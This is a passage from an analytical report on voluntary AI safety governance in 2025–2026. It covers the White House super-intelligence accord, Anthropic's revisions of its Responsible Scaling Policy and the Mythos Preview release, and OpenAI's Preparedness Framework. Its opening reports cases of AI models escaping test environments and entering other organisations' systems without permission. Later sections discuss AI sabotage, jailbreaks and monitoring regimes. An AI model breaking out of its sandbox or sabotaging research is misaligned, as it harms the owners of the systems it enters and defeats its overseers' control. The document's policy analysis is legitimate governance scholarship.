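The next pledge with the American government followed a run of accidents. During 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had also gone beyond the tests. The 2025 frameworks had been especially thin on measures against losing control of a model, where their median score was 6%.

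On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its name uses the term that Trump had told federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges.

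The text takes up a single page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company agrees to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems.
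2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord has no rule about releases. A company must monitor its models and fix problems, but it can release a model before the fixes are finished, and neither the auditor nor the government can block the release. The Accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to deploy. All six companies had also agreed to the Seoul commitments, and signing the Accord didn't cancel that promise. A separate arrangement under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, concerns government access to models before release.

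Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It doesn't impose penalties, put a federal agency in charge of compliance or create a certification system (Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*). Each company judges its own compliance through its staff, its board and an auditor it chooses. The companies don't have to publish their audit results (PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*).

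The signed text had no deadlines, but the White House obtained some at a meeting with the companies on 3 December. SpaceX attended for Musk's side. According to the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the Accord.

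An outsider can check most of these dates, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. The auditors are due a month before the standards, which is a little odd, though they could help write the standards. The White House statement did not specify what the minimum standards would contain. The weakest wording, "will aim", applies to the board committee, the only body in the scheme with authority over management.

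### A first step, or a substitute for one

Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and there is a decent case that he was right, because it asks for several things that Stelling and colleagues had found missing. The table gives their 2025 scores for the five signatories they count as leading developers. Their criteria are close to the Accord's wording but don't match it exactly.

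| What the Accord asks for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal checks on the controls | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent board committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |

OpenAI already had a board safety committee, and its board could reverse a release decision. Anthropic already planned a yearly outside review. For Google, Meta and xAI, keeping the promise would mean a real change in how they supervise their models, at least compared with what their frameworks described. Banks and nuclear operators have used audits and board committees for decades, so the companies can't plausibly claim that nobody knows how to run them.

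The Mondaq article further argues for relying on auditors because a detailed technical rule could be out of date within months and regulators know much less about these models than the companies do. An independent auditor can adapt its tests as the models change, and management is no longer the only judge of whether its own controls work.

A voluntary promise can also turn into law. The Accord says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and within two years California and the European Union had created legal duties based on them. Lawmakers can more easily require a practice that the largest companies already follow, and those companies are less able to argue that it is impossible.

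Critics doubt that the Accord will lead to regulation. In 2023, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the first White House commitments would be a building block for regulation or a "blocker". That question applies more strongly to the Accord, because Trump told reporters at the signing that AI companies should police themselves. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, summed up the companies' message as "We agree not to be regulated", in a post quoted in Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. His summary goes further than the text, which leaves room for legislation, but a company that wanted to delay regulation could have signed the Accord without giving up much.

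Marcus also noticed that the Accord has nothing about the pace of development. Two weeks earlier, Amodei had called for developers to slow down until safeguards caught up, and for regulation requiring every American frontier company to accept outside evaluators. Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed with him. If the three were in an assurance game, a meeting with their main American rivals and the president was a good opportunity to ask for an enforceable rule. They came away with one that nobody enforces, though Trump's opposition may explain that better than any reluctance on their part.

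Other objections concern the drafting. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the Accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves and face no consequences for a breach. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, pointed out that it doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or say how to measure them. It also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or how they should test. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that, without a common auditor or method, two companies could both pass audits of very different difficulty.

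Under the Accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A developer with undemanding controls that work perfectly could get a clean report, while one that tried something harder and partly failed would get a bad one. The chemical industry's experience suggests that this matters a great deal. Companies could pass Responsible Care's outside audits with modest goals, and the audits had no measurable effect.

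The standards that the companies promised for January 2027 could fix some of these problems if they specify what the controls have to achieve. Publishing the audit results would also help, because researchers, customers and legislators could then put pressure on a company that ignored a bad report. INPO's private warnings weren't enough to fix Peach Bottom. An AI auditor who finds that a company's controls don't work can report this to the board committee. If the directors release the model anyway, the Accord gives the auditor no further recourse.

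## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

The Seoul commitments and the Accord leave each developer to write its own rules and judge whether it has kept them. Anthropic has done this longer than any other company. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. In that time it applied the policy to a model it wanted to release, rewrote the policy before the hardest requirements took effect, and held back a model though the policy did not require it to.

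### Safety levels and a promise to pause

The policy began as a set of if-then rules. If a model crossed a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter and mainly concerned people with modest resources who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the policy's central promise that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

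Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose any changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors but can't veto changes to the policy. The policy describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. Power over the policy therefore stays inside the company, although several people share it.

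Anthropic first made heavy use of its power to amend the policy in October 2024. It had reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few lapses, which it disclosed in the policy's version history. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The three-day delay was trivial, and few companies would have disclosed it. The missing techniques matter more, because incomplete tests can make a model look safer than it is.

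The October 2024 version also loosened one trigger. Under the first policy, a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. The new version required only more testing and faster preparation for such a model, because Anthropic had decided that the original threshold was too low to justify ASL-3. But the new version was stricter in another way. It required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of running a fixed list of tests. If the evidence was unclear, the company had to treat the model as if it might be dangerous.

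### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

This burden of proof mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were enough, or if they had passed a threshold and ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. The most visible of these were classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

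In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described how hard this kind of judgement had become. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

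Under the old burden of proof, a borderline result like this one led to stricter safeguards. If an executive eager to release the model had argued that the figures were within the margin of error, that argument would have supported ASL-3. In that respect the rule worked as it should, because it settled the matter without anyone having to believe that the model was dangerous.

It is harder to tell whether the rule changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy sped up work on its classifiers by making safeguards a condition of launching new models. That is plausible, but outsiders can't know what the same people would have done without the policy. By Anthropic's own account, ASL-3 was also feasible at a reasonable cost. The Opus 4 decision therefore shows that a rule can direct a company's work when its leaders broadly agree with the rule and can follow it at a reasonable cost. It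 is much weaker evidence that a rule can constrain leaders who want to ship a model and would lose a lot by waiting.

### Two amendments before the release

Anthropic changed the requirements twice in the two months before it released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. On 31 March, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment would have required a company developing its first ASL-3 model to have its ASL-4 tests ready. Anthropic reasoned that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, so tying them to numbered levels added complexity for no benefit.

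The second amendment, version 2.2, took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which required Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft, except by some of the attackers who are hardest to stop. The only insiders the standard had previously excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

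In the changelog, Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of danger. For biological weapons, the worry was that large numbers of people would obtain a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't add much to the risk. For automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. The argument about sabotage seems sound, but the one about biological weapons is weaker, because one thief who published the weights would give everyone a copy that Anthropic could never recall.

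Anthropic's security may have met the earlier requirement, in which case the amendment only cleaned up the wording of a footnote. If it didn't, Anthropic complied only because it changed the rule. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic has good reason to keep the details of its security secret. An amendment just before a release will always raise the suspicion that a company changed a rule it couldn't meet. Applying changes only to models released after a fixed notice period, say three months, would remove most of that suspicion.

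### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and gave three reasons. The first was that pre-set thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act when a model approached one. The second was that the political climate had moved against regulation. The third was that the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights by the think tank RAND. According to the report, RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

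Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It decided that this would go against the policy's purpose, so it instead separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Reduce the company's own risks to an acceptable level, whatever rivals do | Carry out the company's own plans; recommend a higher standard to the industry |
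| Models near a weapons threshold | Show that the model is far below it, or apply ASL-3 | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Unready safeguards | Pause | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Make a case that the company has dealt with the risks of misaligned models | Recommend a "strong argument" to the industry; promise specific research, monitoring and reports |
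| Timing of assessments | After a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Amendments | Board approval after consulting the trust | Unchanged |

The gap between the two standards is widest for models that automate AI research. Under the industry-wide recommendation, a developer should argue convincingly that nobody could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state. The developer should also show that its own staff, including the chief executive, couldn't do so, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

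Under its plan for itself, Anthropic will fund ambitious security research, log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. It will also test its models' behaviour systematically and get better at finding jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic could complete all these activities and still be unable to make the argument it recommends to everyone else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in the second part of his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that if the recommendations describe what it takes to stay safe, anything less is presumably not enough.

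Anthropic argues that no single company can keep the world safe. In its view, if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic acknowledges in Version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen" and presents the change as preparation for it.

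Anthropic kept some parts of the old policy. It expects to keep meeting the industry-wide standard for basic chemical and biological weapons, and an outsider still checks once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. Anthropic no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one, though it may still choose to stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) overstated this by reporting that the company would not stop in that situation.

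### When Anthropic must wait for its rivals

Anthropic put its competitor clause in Appendix A, which covers three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
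- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own measures are at least as good overall, as far as it can tell.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for a similar cost or less, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

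In a close race, neither of the first two situations may apply. Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards will have one within two months. Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead, and one unsafe competitor is enough to lift the second duty even if the others are careful, so Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to wait. The result is the same if Anthropic can't find out how good the rival's safeguards are.

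Appendix A also reverses the burden of proof that applied to Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards unless it could show that a model was far from the threshold. Under Appendix A, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it is free to proceed when it is unsure. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

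The clause has some merit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with time to spare has the most reason to slow down, and the first situation is aimed at such a leader. The second could encourage rivals to publish proof of their safety measures, knowing that Anthropic would have to match them. That encouragement would be stronger if someone other than Anthropic decided whether the proof was good enough.

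### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Version 3.0 partly makes up for its weaker limits by requiring Anthropic to explain its decisions. In each Risk Report, the company must assess the dangers of its models, explain why it thinks the benefits justify them, and review its past decisions. If it relies on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, it must publish what it knows about those models' capabilities and safeguards, and the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and inform the board and the trust afterwards.

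This promise limits the use of the easiest excuse for an early release, and it fits Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition. But it doesn't specify what the company must decide, and the schedule for full reports need not coincide with any release. A new model can be on sale for months before the next full report, although Anthropic must publish a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

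The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report within a week of when the board does and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may disagree with any of it, including what the company has removed from the public version, but they can't delay a release. Executives will normally have decided before the reviewers finish.

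METR did a review of this kind on the August 2026 report. Anthropic had estimated that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two, the threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures and thought the public version understated it. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

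Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's review before publication, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material affected the review's conclusions. Anthropic reported only that the figure was below two, so METR still gave readers useful information by showing how close it was to two.

### How the thresholds moved

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July 2026. Version 3.2, in April, slightly strengthened outside control by letting the trust demand an external review and requiring it to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, reduced the number of staff guaranteed to see a full Risk Report from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic wanted to keep highly sensitive information within a smaller group as the company grew. The change reduces internal openness, though 200 people are still enough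 to make a cover-up difficult.

The changes to the thresholds are harder to assess. In May 2026, version 3.3 redefined the more serious of the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording covers weapons with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to cross in that respect. But substantial help is no longer enough, because the model must now be able to replace a scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

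Anthropic rewrote the threshold for automated AI research in both April and July. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal pace and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

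Doubling the pace of progress more than doubles a year's gain, because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in one would give a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, while a speed-up of 1.97 would give about 76-fold. Only the first would meet a threshold of 81, although the danger is presumably much the same in both cases.

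Version 3.4 also excluded from the threshold any case where AI made research much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that level progress doesn't qualify. The amendment took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. As with the footnote in 2025, the explanation is reasonable, but the timing makes it harder to trust.

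Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold after all. It disclosed this on 10 November 2026 in an amended IPO prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It had just written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its latest released model, that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Acting on expectations is sensible here, because by the time test results prove that progress has doubled, the research that doubled it is already finished. But it also makes the decision harder to check, because some of the forecasts are confidential.

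Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Whether Appendix A then required a delay depended on its rivals. The first situation would have bound Anthropic only if it had clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a comparable model, in a month when all three leading companies released new flagships. The second would have bound it only if it had strong evidence about the safeguards of every rival that was about to build one. Anthropic could therefore cross the threshold that it had considered dangerous enough to need its own rules and still have no duty under the appendix to slow down.

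Anthropic has done better on its unenforced goals than this might suggest. It keeps them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public targets against which it will grade itself. One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished it on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. However, Anthropic assessed its own work, and it had little reason to abandon this goal because finding jailbreaks also improves its product.

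### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, defended it on the day it came out. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. He thought readers had too easily formed the impression that the company was making commitments it couldn't back out of.

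Anthropic's own staff seem to have encouraged that impression. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalled that employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation he had with them. They contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the state of the art, and told him to hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whom he had always found clear on this point. Another commenter disputed that exception, because Karnofsky had written a report titled *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*.

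This is one person's memory of private conversations, so it can't show what most employees said. Both sides could still be right, because the policy contained an exception that people who worked under it left out when they talked about the rule. Someone who joined the company or gave up campaigning for a law because of those conversations could reasonably feel misled by a revision that the text allowed.

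Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly and in advance, given that it wasn't going to keep the old promise. But he thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments. He argues that a company that withdraws a commitment must lose some trust, even if it had good reasons and never called the commitment binding.

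The exception Karnofsky describes allowed Anthropic to lower its standards if rivals weren't keeping to similar ones. Anthropic could point to gaps in several rivals' frameworks, but no rival had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so the exception doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic could also amend the policy without meeting that condition, so it probably didn't breach the text. The stronger complaint is that for two and a half years it let people treat a revisable plan as a firm promise, while that promise helped its reputation.

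That reputation helps Anthropic recruit. Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practice. If recruits care this much, they can also respond to a broken promise by leaving or never applying. Anthropic rewrote the policy anyway, so it either expected to lose few people or thought the change was worth the loss.

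The old policy could bind people regardless of their values only below the level of the board. A product manager couldn't have released Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards. But the board could replace the whole policy before it became burdensome, and it did so through the proper procedure. Anthropic's leaders used that power openly and kept several safeguards, though other leaders could have followed the same procedure and kept none.

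### Mythos Preview and a restriction nobody required

In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of making it generally available. The company's main concern was that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws would help attackers as much as the people trying to fix them.

Version 3.1 of the policy was in force from 2 to 28 April. Like version 3.0, it had four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. None covered cyberattacks by people using the model, so Mythos Preview could not reach a threshold for that risk, however good it was at hacking. The changelog records no such threshold in any version up to 3.4.

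The other parts of the policy didn't require the restriction either. The weapons threshold called for protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which Anthropic had been using on models for general sale since Opus 4. The company had also promised to report on the risks of sabotage. Appendix A requires a delay in two situations, but both concern only highly capable models, and Anthropic didn't say that it had met that threshold until November. Version 3.1 had just clarified that the company could hold a model back in situations that Appendix A didn't cover, so the policy permitted the restriction but left the decision to the people in charge.

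Anthropic's leaders chose caution and gave up some sales, which counts in their favour. But a more eager team could have sold the model to anyone under the same policy and with the same test results. The decision reflects the leaders' values in April 2026, and a procedural rule is supposed to make such values less important. Anthropic has made later decisions in the same way. That autumn, it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that it had acted "proactively" and that no incident had forced it to.

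This case is a fair argument against relying on a fixed list of thresholds, but a less persuasive one against procedural rules in general. Anthropic's policy did not cover what turned out to be an urgent danger, and a company that did only what the policy required would have released the model, so discretion arguably worked better than the rules here. But if Anthropic had needed an independent reviewer's consent before any general release, the reviewer could have raised the same concern without a threshold for cyberattacks, and an executive eager to release the model couldn't have ignored it.

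### Who gets a model that others can't have

Anthropic chose which organisations received Mythos Preview. Its policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve deployment decisions and check major contracts, including those with deployment partners, but contains no criteria for choosing among partners. At the end of April, the trust gained a say in choosing outside reviewers, but it has no similar role in deciding who gets access to a restricted model.

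Deciding who gets a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software is harder to justify than a company's usual choice of customers. An organisation with access can repair its systems before attackers discover the same flaws, while one without access stays exposed for longer. By choosing the recipients, Anthropic also influenced which banks, hospitals and governments would be safer. Abiri's objection to private rule-making applies here because, even if a company knows best how dangerous its model is, that knowledge doesn't give it the standing to distribute protection among people who never chose it for that role.

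The objection doesn't apply to holding the model back from general sale, which needs little authority. It also doesn't show that Anthropic should have waited for someone better placed to choose who got access. General release would have given the model to attackers too. If no public body was ready to draw up a list of organisations, Anthropic had to draw one up itself or withhold a useful defensive tool from everyone, which would have protected nobody.

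Anthropic could still have made the choice of who got access less arbitrary by publishing a procedure for it. Daniels and Sabin's four conditions for health insurers adapt quite well to this. The company would publish its criteria and the reasons for them. Each criterion would have to be relevant to security, as are the number of people who depend on an organisation's software and how quickly the organisation can repair a flaw. Applicants could appeal against a refusal, and someone outside the company would check that it had followed the procedure.

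Suppose the two applicants for the last place are a large bank that already spends millions on Anthropic's products and a small charity that maintains free software used by thousands of hospitals. Without published criteria, a salesperson could easily argue for the bank, and the charity would never know why it lost. Under the criteria above, the charity has a strong claim, and the company would have to explain publicly why it chose the bank instead. This would be true even if the executive making the decision cared only about revenue, as long as someone outside the company could see the applications.

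Appeals under such a procedure would take time, during which software flaws would stay unfixed, and a public list of recipients could help attackers work out who doesn't yet have access to the model. A company could limit both problems by admitting a small first group quickly, publishing its criteria before it admits a second, and giving the full list only to the outside checker. Organisations can now qualify for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes, but Anthropic still sets the requirements and decides who meets them.

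## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-6 Astra decisions

Anthropic rewrote its strictest requirements before any of its models could trigger them. OpenAI's were still in force in August 2026, when the company concluded that its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the highest level of danger in its Preparedness Framework. Its release is therefore a more direct test of how a voluntary rule affects a developer's decisions when a model reaches the rule's threshold.

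### Who tests, who advises and who decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on every model due for release that might reach a new capability threshold. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory trials by outsiders. It weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, so a high score doesn't settle the question.

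The group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can then recommend release, more testing of the safeguards, or different release conditions.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can reject the group's advice, accept any remaining risk, or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. He also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so he has the final say on them too. At Anthropic, the board must approve amendments.

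OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course "where necessary". Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the directors don't have to approve a release beforehand, so it goes ahead unless they step in.

OpenAI's board can find it difficult to step in. On 17 November 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Other investors pressed for Altman's return. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it couldn't do so and keep the company together.

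That dispute wasn't about a particular release, and blocking a release is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive. Staff might side with the directors if they thought a model was dangerous. But the releases that are hardest to stop are worth a lot to investors and to employees who own shares. Directors who expect both groups to back the chief executive may hesitate to overrule him, even if the framework allows it.

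### What "High" and "Critical" require

OpenAI tracks the usual three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a broad goal.

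OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High. It must also protect the model's weights during development. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs further safeguards before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, in case the model acts against its instructions.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must control the risk throughout development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework also requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

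This looks like the firmest rule in the document, but OpenAI hadn't written the standard. The appendix gives detailed examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. The halt would end once OpenAI had decided what the standard had to contain. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, which would presumably have filled the gap. A 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already said that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models and that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

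### From the 2023 text to the 2025 text

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, a month after Altman's return, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigned the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version keeps the group but doesn't assign the testing to a named team.

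The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a review on LessWrong, says that releasing a Medium model was acceptable. The reviewer interprets Critical to mean that OpenAI should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. In 2025, OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its work. The reviewer partly agreed, but had found the extra levels useful for judging how close a model was to the dangerous levels.

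A bigger change was in when OpenAI had to test. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the 2023 rules required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. The 2025 version ties most testing to deployment, and calls for tests during development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. That left OpenAI a good deal of discretion over when to test unreleased models, including the kind that caused its worst incident in 2026.

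The 2025 version also took persuasion off the list of tracked dangers and moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research. But its rules for checking safeguards were stricter. OpenAI had previously checked them by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. This is a poor check, because a model that refuses every dangerous question in a test may still answer once a user finds the right trick. The new version required OpenAI to assess each safeguard separately, with a measure of how well it works and a threshold it should reach.

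In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as an explanation of how its practices fit Californian and European law (OpenAI, 2026). This did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still applied when Astra arrived that August.

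### If a rival releases first

The 2025 version includes a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
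- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Anthropic's Appendix A reverses the burden of proof. If neither company knows what its competitors are doing, Anthropic may proceed under its clause, but OpenAI has to keep its full safeguards under its own. OpenAI also can't use its clause in secret under its own rules, which makes it harder to cheat by falsely claiming that a rival has been careless.

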